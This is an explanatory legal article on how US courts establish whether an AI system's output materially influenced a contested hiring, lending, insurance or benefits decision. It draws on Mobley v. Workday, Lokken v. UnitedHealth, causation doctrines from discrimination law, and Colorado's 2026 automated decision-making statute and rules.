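# How courts establish whether an AI system materially influenced a contested decision

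## How an AI output enters a decision and how a court examines it

Employers, lenders, insurers and government agencies use AI systems to score, rank and label applicants, or to recommend what to do with an application. When someone contests a refused job, loan or benefit, a court may have to establish whether the system's output materially influenced the decision, meaning that its effect was large enough to meet the legal test that governs the claim. Some outputs have no effect on the decision and others determine it before any employee opens the file, but the person refused may get the same letter in either case.

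The dispute often resembles the one between Derek Mobley and Workday, which sells recruiting software to employers. Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday pages and says he was rejected each time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and had been rejected by 1:50 a.m. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), accepted such night-time rejection emails as grounds for inferring an automated decision. Workday denies this. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the company said its AI tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else". An employer in the same position would probably answer that one of its recruiters rejected Mobley.

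Each side can be partly right. If an employer set the software in March to reject everyone below a certain score, a person chose that rule, but no person made a choice when the software applied it at 1:50 a.m.

### The path from data to decision

The process starts with data about the affected person (the applicant or claimant whom the decision concerns), such as a résumé or credit history. A model, the part of the system that has learned patterns from earlier cases, converts the data into an output, which may be a score, rank, label, recommendation or passage of text. The deployer (the employer, lender, insurer or agency using the system) has usually set up either a cut-off that divides scores into pass and fail or a screen that shows the output beside a name. If the process includes a reviewer, that person then sees the output and makes or approves the decision.

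Workday's Candidate Skills Match, discussed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), works this way. The tool extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and gives the employer a label of "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". Employers can switch the tool on or off. Workday says they can also leave its AI features on and ignore them.

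The cut-off deserves as much attention as the model. An applicant who scores 61 gets an interview if the cut-off is 60 and a rejection if it is 65, though the model's score is the same. Saying that "the software decided" fails to distinguish the developer's model from the deployer's choice of cut-off.

In her 2024 order in the Mobley case, Judge Rita Lin drew a related distinction between Workday's tools and a spreadsheet. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort workers by birthdate and drop everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable as the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools do take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. A fast rejection is also weaker evidence of AI involvement than it looks, because a simple rule written by the employer, such as rejecting anyone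 who answers "no" to a question about a required licence, works just as quickly without AI.

### Four ways an output can act

An AI output can decide an application automatically. For example, a card issuer may set its system to decline every application scoring below 620 and to send the rejection letter itself. This leaves fairly good evidence: the setting in force that day, timestamps seconds apart, a system account's name instead of an employee's, and no sign that anyone opened the file. Nobody has to reconstruct a reviewer's thinking, but the parties may still dispute which rule caused the denial, since the applicant may also have fallen short of the issuer's minimum income.

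When an AI system filters out cases before anyone looks at them, its influence is harder to spot from inside the organisation. The deployer may sincerely believe that people make all its decisions when the filter makes most of them. Suppose a hiring tool receives 1,000 applications and passes 200 to a recruiter, who picks ten. The recruiter can truthfully testify to having chosen freely, but that testimony doesn't show that anyone considered the other 800. More useful evidence comes from comparing everyone who applied with everyone whose application the recruiter could have viewed, and from finding applications whose status changed before anyone had viewed them.

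Some tools only set the order in which a person reviews cases. A recruiter with 400 ranked applications may read the top 60, fill the interview slots and stop. In a sense, the software has not rejected the applicant ranked 310th, but that applicant had little chance of an interview. With twelve applicants, the same ranking might hardly matter. Showing its effect requires the applicant's rank at the time, the sort setting and a log of how far down the list the recruiter read. This evidence is easily lost, because a rank depends on who else had applied and a system may recalculate it without saving the old one. In a benefits agency, a high rank can be a disadvantage, because a fraud-detection queue puts the claims that look riskiest at the top for investigation.

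The hardest disputes arise when the AI output is advice to a human reviewer. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, families of two people who had Medicare Advantage coverage (private plans that provide federal Medicare benefits) challenge the insurer's use of nH Predict, a predictive tool, in decisions about care after a hospital stay. They allege that the tool supplanted physicians' judgment. According to *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the company answers that the tool only supports care and that qualified physicians decide. The records of an advised decision contain the tool's output, the decision, perhaps some notes, and how long the reviewer had the file open. A match between output and decision proves little by itself, because a physician who copied the prediction and one who reached the same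 view from the medical chart leave the same two entries.

One output can affect the same person in several of these ways. A "low" label might move an application down the list and then influence how the recruiter reads it. Workday argued in 2025 that it does not "recommend" or screen out applicants. Judge Lin understood the company to be arguing that its system cannot reject anyone without some participation by the employer, and she did not accept that this settled the issue. She held that participating in a decision is a broader concept than automatic rejection.

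### Who holds the traces

The developer (the organisation that builds or supplies the system) usually has the model versions, the test results and the code that computes the output. If it also hosts the service, it may have the outputs. Workday told the court that it can see which customers have enabled AI features and, if a customer consents, can look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match result. Its contracts bar it from accessing applicants' confidential data without the customer's consent or a court order.

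The deployer knows its cut-offs and settings. It also has the instructions it gave staff, the final decision, the files of the people who succeeded, and any targets that rewarded reviewers for speed or for following the tool. The reviewer has notes and emails but may not remember the decision, since someone who handled 200 files that day will rarely recall a particular one.

That leaves the affected person with a copy of the application and a refusal letter. Job seekers have sued Eightfold, another hiring platform, alleging that it evaluates them with data they cannot see or dispute, as Rumage (2026) reports in *These Job Seekers Say AI Unfairly Blocked Them From Work*.

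The choice of defendant affects which evidence the plaintiff has to seek from outside the lawsuit. Arshon Harper, who represents himself, sued the employer, Sirius XM, over a screening tool called iCIMS that he says scored and ranked him for roughly 150 positions. Metz Lewis' *The Monday Coffee Brief* (2026) describes the case as still in its early stages. If an outside developer keeps the scoring records in a case like Harper's, the plaintiff has to seek the most informative documents separately, from a company that is not a party. Mobley has the opposite difficulty. He sued the developer, but the recruiters who may or may not have read his applications work for its customers.

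### The stages of a civil case

A civil case in a United States federal court begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks for a remedy. The defendant may respond with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiff has no claim even if every alleged fact is true. Bussing calls this a legal "So what?" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. The judge takes the alleged facts as true and decides whether they make the claim plausible, meaning more than merely possible but not necessarily probable.

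Mobley's first complaint failed this test in January 2024. He filed again with details of his applications and rejections, and part of the case survived in July 2024. The number of rejections, their timing and the allegations about biased training data together supported a plausible inference that the algorithms were rejecting him automatically. Judge Lin did not find that they had done so, and nobody had yet produced a log.

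The parties obtain logs and similar records through discovery, the stage at which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Once discovery ends, either side may move for summary judgment, asking the judge to decide without a trial because no important fact is in real dispute. Suppose a reviewer swears that she ignored an applicant's score, but the system's log shows that she had the file open for four seconds. A judge would probably leave that conflict for trial. If the log shows that the system never computed a score for the applicant, the judge may reject the claim without a trial.

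At trial, a jury or a judge sitting alone weighs the evidence. The plaintiff must prove the case by a "preponderance of the evidence", which U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains as more likely than not. If the evidence balances exactly, the plaintiff loses. This burden is hard to meet in AI cases because the plaintiff usually has the fewest records.

The standard of proof concerns how sure the jury must be, not how large a part the output played. If jurors think it 55 percent likely that a low rank changed the decision, they should find that it did. The causation test in the statute or contract at issue determines whether a slight contribution is enough, even when jurors are certain the rank made one.

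Few cases go through every stage. Parties often settle, and group claims add further steps. Mobley filed in February 2023. The court approved a plan for notifying potential members of the group in December 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. The judge refused Workday a mid-case appeal in July 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page. After more than three years, the parties were still arguing over which claims could go forward.

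### When the decision-maker is a government agency

A person who is refused a public benefit usually follows a different process, appealing first within the agency. A court then reviews the agency's decision without a jury or ordinary discovery, generally using the administrative record, the set of papers the agency had before it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most review of federal agencies, a court sets aside a decision that is arbitrary, capricious or contrary to law. Where the test for the agency's factual findings is "substantial evidence", the agency needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. This standard is lower than "more likely than not", and the judge may have to uphold a finding that he or she would not have made. A claimant who wins often gets a new decision from the agency rather than the benefit itself.

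An agency that relied on a score it never explained may therefore lose for failing to give reasons, even if nobody can say what the caseworker would have done without the score. Courts can, however, overlook an error that plainly made no difference. If the agency left the score out of the administrative record, the judge may never learn that it existed, and the claimant must first persuade the court to have the record completed. States have their own review statutes. A claimant who challenges a whole system, for instance as a denial of due process, can often bring an ordinary civil suit, which allows discovery.

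### Use, effect and unlawfulness

People arguing about AI decisions often conflate three questions that each need separate proof: whether the deployer used the system on this person, whether the output changed this decision, and whether that effect was unlawful.

Use means that the feature was on, it produced an output about this person, and the output was passed on. A software subscription does not establish all of this, and one platform can contain several AI products. Use alone can be enough at a preliminary stage. Judge Lin's 2025 order allowed applicants aged 40 and over to receive notice of the age claim if Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and the result either reached the employer or was an automatic rejection. How much weight each employer gave the result did not matter at that stage, which Workday can reopen after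 discovery.

Whether the output changed the decision depends on what the deployer would have decided if the output had been absent or different. If an employer's tool labels two applicants "low" and one of them lacks a licence that the job requires, the label may have hurt only the other applicant's chances. How much this matters depends on the remedy sought. Judge Lin reasoned that applicants who intend to apply again can seek an order stopping the practice because they had to compete on an unequal footing, whatever their qualifications. Their qualifications could still affect whether they can claim money.

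An output can also change a decision lawfully, as when a borrower's credit score falls because of missed payments and the lender refuses the loan. Whether the influence is unlawful depends on the claim. In July 2024, the court let Mobley's disparate impact claims proceed. Such claims concern a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended the harm. The court dismissed his claims of intentional race and age discrimination, which involved the same software and rejections, for lack of facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate.

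In the Lokken case, whether the tool was used is harder to separate from whether it changed the outcome. The surviving claims rest on promises in the insurer's policies that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so replacing them with the tool could itself be a breach, even if a physician would also have refused the care. The patient's loss from that breach might still depend on what a physician would have decided. UnitedHealth asked to begin discovery with the single question of whether nH Predict, instead of physicians, had been used on the plaintiffs' claims. According to ArentFox Schiff, the court refused because the factual and legal issues were too "enmeshed" to take one at a time.

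## The causation tests that decide what must be proved

A discrimination case over an AI output often involves two causal links, one from the protected trait to the output and one from the output to the decision. An applicant who lost a job because of a low score must also connect the score to her age or race, or to a practice that disadvantages her group. The claims open to her differ in which link she must prove and who bears the burden.

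In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old Black woman applies for a job. The employer's tool scores applications out of 100 and ranks them, and a recruiter interviews everyone who scores 70 or more. She scores 64 and ranks well down the list. The tool deducted eight points because of the year and place of her degree, and ten because she lacks a certificate that the job posting lists as preferred but not required. For simplicity, we assume the eight points reflect her age in an age claim and her race in a race claim.

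### But-for cause

A factor is a but-for cause if the decision would have been different without it. The leading authority for intentional age discrimination is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services, Inc.* (2009). Jack Gross was 54 when his employer moved many of his duties to a woman in her early forties. The trial judge told jurors to find for him if age "played a part or a role" in the change, unless the employer proved that it would have demoted him anyway. The Supreme Court held that jurors should never hear such an instruction in a case under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which prohibits action "because of" age. The Court read those words as requiring but-for cause. The plaintiff has to prove it, and the burden never moves to the employer, even if age was plainly one of the motives.

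A decision can have more than one but-for cause. Without the eight-point deduction, the applicant would have scored 72, enough for an interview. Restoring the ten points for the certificate instead would have given her 74. Each deduction is a but-for cause, so the employer can't defeat the claim merely by pointing out that she lacked the certificate. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), about employees fired for being gay or transgender, used the example of a collision that happened both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal a turn.

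The result changes if she started from a lower base and scored 58. Restoring only the eight points gives 66, and restoring only the ten gives 68. Removing either deduction alone would not have changed the decision, though without both she would have scored 76. Her age claim therefore fails a strict but-for test. Tort law has sometimes relaxed that test when each of two causes would have been enough, as when two fires merge and burn down a house. It is doubtful that an age plaintiff could use that exception after *Gross*.

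Section 1981, the 1866 civil rights provision that guarantees equal rights to make contracts regardless of race, uses the same but-for test. The Supreme Court settled this in *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020). A Black-owned television network said that Comcast had refused its channels because of race, and the appeals court had allowed the claim to proceed on the allegation that race played "some role". The Supreme Court required the network to allege from the start, and eventually prove, that Comcast would have acted differently but for race. This requirement is awkward for someone turned down by software, because she must plausibly allege but-for causation before she has seen any scores.

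*Comcast* left open whether section 1981 protects only the final contract or also the process of getting one. Justice Ginsburg, writing separately, argued that it protects the process too, giving the example of a lender that demands one reference letter from white borrowers and five from Black borrowers. If Ginsburg is right, the applicant who scored 58 may still have a claim even though she would have missed the interview without the deduction, because a white applicant would not have faced that deduction.

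The causation test for age discrimination is looser when the employer is a federal agency. According to the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights (OCWR, 2020), the Supreme Court held in *Babb v. Wilkie* that a federal agency violates the Age Discrimination in Employment Act if age considerations have "tainted" a personnel action. An applicant must still prove but-for causation to obtain back pay or the job.

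### Motivating factor and the same-decision defence

Title VII, the main federal statute on race and sex discrimination at work, sets an easier test for plaintiffs, who can establish a violation by proving that race or sex was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated the employer. Congress added this test in 1991, replacing a Supreme Court rule under which an employer escaped liability by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. As the *Comcast* opinion explains, that proof now affects only remedies. An employer that succeeds with it does not have to pay damages or reinstate the plaintiff, but the finding of discrimination stands and the court may still issue an order against the practice.

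The applicant who scored 58 could therefore win a Title VII claim that she would lose under *Gross*, but she might recover very little money. The word "motivating" also presents a difficulty, because somebody must have had the motive, and the recruiter who worked from the tool's ranking may have had none.

### A biased report and an unbiased manager

The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a human version of this problem in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and Army reservist. His supervisor resented his military duties and had asked a colleague to help "get rid of him". The supervisor gave him a disciplinary warning for breaking a rule that, he said, did not exist. Her boss later reported him for ignoring the warning. A vice president of human resources, who had nothing against reservists, then read his file and fired him.

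The appeals court ruled for the hospital because the vice president had looked into the matter herself. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of prohibited hostility, intends the act to bring about the dismissal or other penalty, and the act is a proximate cause of it, meaning that the connection is reasonably direct. The final decision-maker's judgment does not automatically break that connection, and an investigation breaks it only if it leads to the dismissal for reasons unrelated to the biased act. Lawyers call these "cat's paw" cases, after a fable in which a monkey gets a cat to pull chestnuts from the fire. *Staub* arose under a statute protecting military service, but the statute's "motivating factor" wording closely resembles Title VII's.

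A good enough review can still protect the employer. *No 'Cat's Paw' Liability if Decision-Makers Conducted Their Own Investigations* (Deschenaux, 2022) reports an appeals ruling about a woman fired after taking medical leave. Her employer had told other managers to investigate independently and decide whether to adopt her supervisor's recommendation, and the court held that this broke the causal chain.

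### Whether *Staub* works for software

*Staub*'s reasoning on causation applies fairly easily to AI scores. If a supervisor's report can remain a proximate cause after a vice president has exercised her judgment, so can a score after a recruiter has looked at it. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) relies on *Staub* to argue that a biased input can support liability "even when a human ratifies it".

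The other half is about motive, where the analogy is weak. The *Staub* majority considered an unbiased manager who relies on a report that was prompted by discrimination but whose author did not intend the dismissal. The Court said discrimination might then be a "causal factor" in the dismissal, but calling it a motivating one would be a considerable stretch. A ranking tool's output is at best like that report, because software has no intentions. A plaintiff who wants to use *Staub* therefore has to find a person behind the output who meant to exclude people like her.

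Sometimes there will be a culprit. If a manager set the eight-point deduction to keep older people out, the tool is just the manager's instrument. The culprit could also work for the developer. Judge Lin's July 2024 order in the Mobley case describes a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, when the employers don't know it does so. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. The judge reasoned that nobody would be liable in that case unless the vendor could be. This was one of her grounds for treating a developer as the employer's agent when the employer has handed it part of the hiring.

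More often the bias will come from old data. Suppose the tool learned from ten-year-old ratings in which managers marked older employees down. Those managers may have been prejudiced, but they hardly intended this applicant to miss this interview. A developer that discovers the pattern and keeps selling the tool is a harder case. Under a footnote in *Staub*, intent includes believing that a consequence is substantially certain. But that definition concerns whether someone intended the dismissal, not whether hostility to a protected group was the reason for it. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, which Judge Lin applied to Mobley's intentional discrimination claims, awareness of a discriminatory effect is not enough.

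Justice Alito, who agreed with the result in *Staub* but not the reasoning, would have asked whether the official merely rubber-stamped the recommendation. If so, in his view, the employer had delegated the decision to whoever made the recommendation. This test suits a recruiter who approves every ranking. Chang uses a similar idea to decide when a developer counts as an agent, treating a recommendation that recruiters almost never override as equivalent to an automatic rejection. But the test only identifies who decided, not their motive, so where nobody meant to discriminate, the applicant needs a claim that doesn't depend on motive.

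### Disparate impact

Under the elements that Judge Lin's order applied, a plaintiff claiming disparate impact must show a significant disparity affecting a protected group, identify the specific practice at issue, and show that the practice caused the disparity. Because causation now concerns the group rather than the individual, our applicant can't establish a disparity from her own score, just as a driver suing Uber in an earlier California case could not establish one from his own termination. But once she has group evidence, the recruiter's state of mind no longer matters.

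The employer may still justify the practice as job-related and necessary. The eight points for the year and place of a degree look hard to defend on that ground. The certificate might be easier to defend, even if fewer older applicants have it.

Much of the argument is about what counts as the practice. Workday objected that Mobley had not identified a specific practice because its tools differ from one employer to the next. Judge Lin found that plausibly alleging a common discriminatory component was enough at that stage. Defining the practice narrowly can help a plaintiff. Under *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), which Chang applies to recommendation tools, a plaintiff can challenge a discriminatory step in a selection process even if the final hires are balanced. An employer whose screening tool rejects too many Black applicants can't cure the problem by having recruiters favour the Black applicants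 who remain.

Title VII makes an exception under which a court may treat an employer's whole decision-making process as one practice if the plaintiff demonstrates that its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". The exception probably matters more for the steps around an opaque model than for the model itself. A plaintiff can usually challenge a score as a single practice without knowing how the model weighs its 200 inputs. She has more trouble if the employer saved only final rejections, because she can't tell whether the score, the cut-off or the recruiter produced the disparity. That is a good argument for analysing the process as a whole. The age statute has no equivalent exception.

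Housing cases have produced a stricter approach to causation. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact but called for "robust causality". According to the passage quoted in Loyola University New Orleans' *Discriminatory Effect*, a claim that relies on a statistical disparity "must fail" unless the plaintiff can point to a policy that causes the disparity.

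Courts disagree about how much this adds. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reads it strictly. In *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co* (2019), summarised by Justia, it upheld the dismissal of a challenge to Dallas-area landlords who refused federal housing vouchers. According to Loyola's manual, the resulting test requires either that a change in how the defendant enforced the policy caused the disparity, or that the policy itself made the minority group dominant among those it affects. Morris-Sammons (2025), in *Pleading for Housing Justice*, objects that this kind of analysis leaves out the history of segregation.

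The strict reading would favour a landlord whose AI tenant-screening score reproduces existing differences in credit or eviction records, because the landlord could argue that those differences existed before the software. That defence should be much weaker in employment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which established disparate impact under Title VII, the Supreme Court held the company's high-school diploma requirement unlawful even though Black applicants had fewer diplomas for reasons that long predated it. A tool that turns an existing difference into a rejection does much the same thing as the diploma requirement.

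Alcorn (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making in Employment* that the opacity of models adds to the difficulty. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) describes a scholarly dispute over whether legal causation is an insurmountable obstacle to claims about algorithms, and warns that statistical and legal causation do not always match. For disparate impact, however, the plaintiff must show a causal link between the practice and the group's disadvantage, but not that the model "used" race or age internally.

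### When the promise is about who decides

A contract claim does not require a protected trait. The surviving Lokken claims, for example, depend on the insurer's promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide. In a discovery order, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota quotes the trial judge's clarification that the plaintiffs may sue only over terms in the insurer's coverage documents.

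On this claim the families have to prove that the people named in the documents did not make the decision. They do not have to prove that the tool was biased, or even inaccurate. The standard will be easy to apply if no physician opened the file. If a physician spent a minute on it and adopted the tool's prediction, the court will have to decide what "made by" a physician means. The discrimination cases offer limited help with that question, because the answer depends on what this insurer promised.

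### One applicant under every test

Suppose the employer had similarly promised that a recruiter would assess every application. The table compares the applicant's claims at the two scores. For the intentional claims, it assumes she can identify someone who set the deduction in order to discriminate and whose conduct counts as the employer's.

| Claim | Score of 64 (72 without the eight points) | Score of 58 (66 without the eight points) |
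|---|---|---|
| Intentional age discrimination, private employer | Wins | Loses |
| Race discrimination under section 1981 | Wins | Loses over the interview; may have a claim over the unequal process |
| Intentional race discrimination under Title VII | Wins, with damages available | Wins, but without damages or an order to hire her |
| Disparate impact under Title VII | Wins if the group evidence holds up and the employer can't justify the deduction | The practice may still be unlawful, but she has little claim to back pay |
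| Breach of the promise | Wins if no recruiter assessed her | Wins on the same condition, probably with little loss to recover |

The burden of proof matters most when the scores are missing. In the age claim, the plaintiff has to show that she would have reached 70 without the deduction. Under Title VII, once she has proved a discriminatory motive, the employer has to show that she would have fallen short of 70 even without the deduction. If nobody kept the scores and there is no other evidence, her age claim fails, and so does the employer's same-decision defence under Title VII.

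### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Disparate-impact claims best suit software because they don't require proof of a motive, but federal agencies have largely stopped supporting them. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, declares a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability and directs agencies to give its enforcement low priority, expressly including enforcement under Title VII. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment statutes, had removed its guidance on AI hiring tools from its website that January. In December 2025, as Chang recounts, the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact rules under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funds. Private plaintiffs had been unable to sue under those rules since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so the change mainly limits enforcement by the government.

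In AI hiring cases, the loss of the EEOC may matter less than it appears. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the order, the agency had never brought its own suit over an employer's use of AI. It had supported Mobley with a brief in 2024. Applicants lose mainly the prospect of an agency with investigative powers taking up a case they can't afford to bring.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Title VII's disparate-impact provisions remain in force. A job applicant must still file a charge with the EEOC before suing, but if the agency takes no action, she can obtain a notice allowing her to sue. Borrowers have less protection because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has moved to take disparate impact out of Regulation B, its rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the Act itself has no disparate-impact clause like Title VII's.

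Whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute depends on the court's location. Judge Lin has allowed them to, but the federal appeals courts based in Chicago and Atlanta have held that only existing employees can. Workday argued that her position depended on deference to the EEOC that the Supreme Court ended in 2024, but she rejected this argument in March 2026. Bussing explains that courts no longer have to defer to agencies' readings of statutes but may still find them persuasive.

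State law provides another route. California's October 2025 employment regulations define an employer's agent to include someone who performs a traditional employer function through an automated decision system. But in the March 2026 ruling, Judge Lin required non-residents suing under California law to allege facts connecting their claims to the state. The job seekers suing Eightfold avoid having to prove discrimination by suing under federal and California consumer-reporting statutes, which regulate how companies compile and share reports about people.

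## Statutory thresholds for AI influence

Courts developed the causation tests for discrimination claims in cases about human managers. Some legislatures and regulators have since written thresholds for AI, which define how much an output must contribute before the law treats it as part of a decision. Most of these thresholds determine only which tools a law regulates, so a plaintiff who shows that an output met one must still prove wrongdoing. They are nevertheless the closest thing to a legal definition of material influence, and Colorado's is the most detailed.

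### Colorado's two-part definition

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed into law on 14 May 2026, regulates automated decision-making technology that a deployer uses to "materially influence" decisions about jobs, credit, housing, education, insurance, health care or public benefits. Under the Act's definition, the output must be a "non-de minimis" factor in the decision, meaning more than a minimal one, and must also affect the outcome. The Act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, so no court has applied it yet.

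The second part can be read in two ways. "Affects the outcome" suggests but-for causation, but the Act then lists ways of affecting an outcome: ranking, scoring or classifying the person, recommending a result, constraining the decision, or "otherwise meaningfully altering how" someone makes it. A ranking can alter how a recruiter works through applications without changing the result for an applicant the recruiter would have rejected in any order. On a strict reading of "outcome", the ranking did not materially influence that rejection. The list probably supports the opposite conclusion, since it includes ranking as a way of affecting an outcome.

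The Act replaced a 2024 statute that never took effect. Under that statute, an output had to be a "substantial factor", which meant only that it assisted the decision and was capable of altering it. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, written about the proposal behind the new Act, calls "materially influence" a higher bar. In practice, someone must now examine what the output did in a decision, not just what it could have done.

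The Act excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses. It also excludes calculators, databases and spell-checkers, along with any tool that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. A separate exclusion for fraud prevention may exempt the fraud-detection queues that some benefits agencies use. Most of the Act doesn't apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except as employers, so a Colorado patient in the position of the Lokken families would gain little from it.

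### Two candidate tests

The Act lets the attorney general clarify "materially influence" by rule. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law proposed two definitions of a minimal factor and invited the public to choose between them (*Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026). Under the broad test (Standard 1), a factor is minimal only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and it does not become minimal just because other factors mattered more. Under the narrow test (Standard 2), an output is minimal unless it was a "substantial factor", and it may be minimal where independent factors played "a significantly larger role". The narrow test reuses the 2024 phrase "substantial factor" but gives it a much more demanding meaning.

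Both tests came with the same presumption. Suppose a recruiter looked at the 58-year-old applicant's score of 64 and then rejected her. The score was about her, the recruiter reviewed it before deciding, and it was consistent with the rejection. Those three facts raise a presumption that the score materially influenced the decision, and the employer has to rebut it.

The tests differ in what counts as a rebuttal. Under the broad test, the employer could show that the recruiter recorded a judgment before the score was available, or never looked at the score. Under the narrow test, it could show that the recruiter reviewed substantial other information, that this information supported the rejection, and that the recruiter had the knowledge and authority to decide on that basis. A recruiter who saw the score first can meet all three conditions even if the score affected how she read the résumé.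 The narrow test therefore measures the quality of the review at least as much as the influence of the score.

### The comments and the final rules

Financial firms wanted the narrow test. AFSA's *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Proposed Rules* (2026), from a trade group for consumer lenders, argued that the broad test would make nearly every model output in a credit decision material. SIFMA's *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Draft Rules* (2026), for the securities industry, asked for a strengthened version of the narrow test. It also asked the department to recognise that automated sorting of cases for human review has no material influence. That request goes too far if the sorting determines which cases a person opens.

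Crenshaw (2026) made the best business objection to the presumption in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Crenshaw argued that the "consistent with the outcome" condition confuses correlation with causation, and that the presumption penalises accuracy because it applies even when a trained reviewer independently agrees with an accurate tool. It is fair to say that a match alone doesn't show influence, but a presumption only decides who has to bring the evidence, and the deployer is the party that can find out what its reviewer read. Dropping the condition and changing nothing else would also widen the presumption, because it would then cover decisions that went against the output.

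Consumer groups thought the drafts were too lenient. At the October hearing, a lawyer for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) testified that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility, as EPIC reported.

According to Crenshaw, the department's interim draft of 6 October adopted the narrow test but borrowed from the broad one the idea that a consistently applied cut-off can rebut the presumption. Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November. The wording he quotes covers an output "reviewed by the Deployer", where the August draft had "the decision-maker". This change may extend the presumption to a score that a junior recruiter saw but the hiring manager did not. Staney, who writes for recruiters, advises them that the state assumes a match score mattered once a recruiter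 has seen it. To rebut this, an employer needs evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time they had and whether they could disagree with the score.

An employer that rebuts the presumption avoids the Act's duties for that decision, which include notifying the applicant, offering human reconsideration where commercially reasonable, and keeping compliance records for three years. Skipping the records would still be unwise, because the employer can hardly rebut the presumption without them.

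### Three tools under both tests

Suppose a Colorado employer gives its recruiters a résumé summariser. If the tool only condenses, as in "Six years in retail, two as shift manager", it falls outside the Act whichever test applies. "Limited leadership experience" is an inference, because the August draft counts any opinion or characterisation as one, and an inference can trigger the presumption. A recruiter who also read the full résumé could probably rebut the presumption under the narrow test, but under the broad test she would need something like a note of her own view, made before she opened the summary.

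The exclusion can cover a summarising tool that changes the outcome of a decision. If a summary leaves out an applicant's certificate, and the recruiter, who reads nothing else, rejects her for lacking one, the omission is a but-for cause of the rejection even though the tool only summarised. NetChoice, a technology trade group, asked the department for concrete examples of what falls inside and outside the exclusion, and this one would be worth including.

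Recruiters may often ignore a ranking tool, so that perhaps four in ten of the people they interview come from the bottom half of its list. That habit is useful background for the employer, but both tests concern the decision about the individual applicant. If a recruiter studied an applicant's file, found the case close and rejected her because of her poor rank, the ranking meets the broad test. It may not meet the narrow test, because the file influenced the decision far more. The narrow test can therefore dismiss as minimal an output that was a but-for cause of the rejection, meaning that the applicant would have been interviewed without it.

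If the recruiter stopped reading at number 60 and the applicant was number 310, it doesn't help the employer that the recruiter ignored the ranks among the first 60. Nobody reviewed any other information about her, so nothing else could have played a larger role. The ranking probably meets either test.

The effect of a hard cut-off depends on what it applies to. If the system rejects everyone whose AI score is below 70, the output decides the case and both tests are met. If the employer rejects everyone with a grade average below 3.0, an AI score in the same file makes no difference to those rejections. The broad test used almost this example as a rebuttal. The August version of the narrow test fitted it badly because its rebuttals were all written for cases where a person reviews information, which doesn't happen with an automatic grade cut-off. The interim draft fixed this by referring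 to cut-offs.

The grade cut-off may itself be a regulated tool. Colorado's definition covers technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce an output, whether or not it learns from data. Read literally, the definition could include a simple rule that rejects anyone without a licence. Crenshaw asked the department to confirm that fixed "if-then" rules are outside the Act, arguing that they exercise no discretion. In a discrimination case, a developer could defend itself by showing that such a rule, and not its AI, rejected the applicant, but that distinction may not matter under the Colorado Act.

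### California and New York City

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which also apply from 1 January 2027, set a much higher threshold. They cover a tool only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that this means the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

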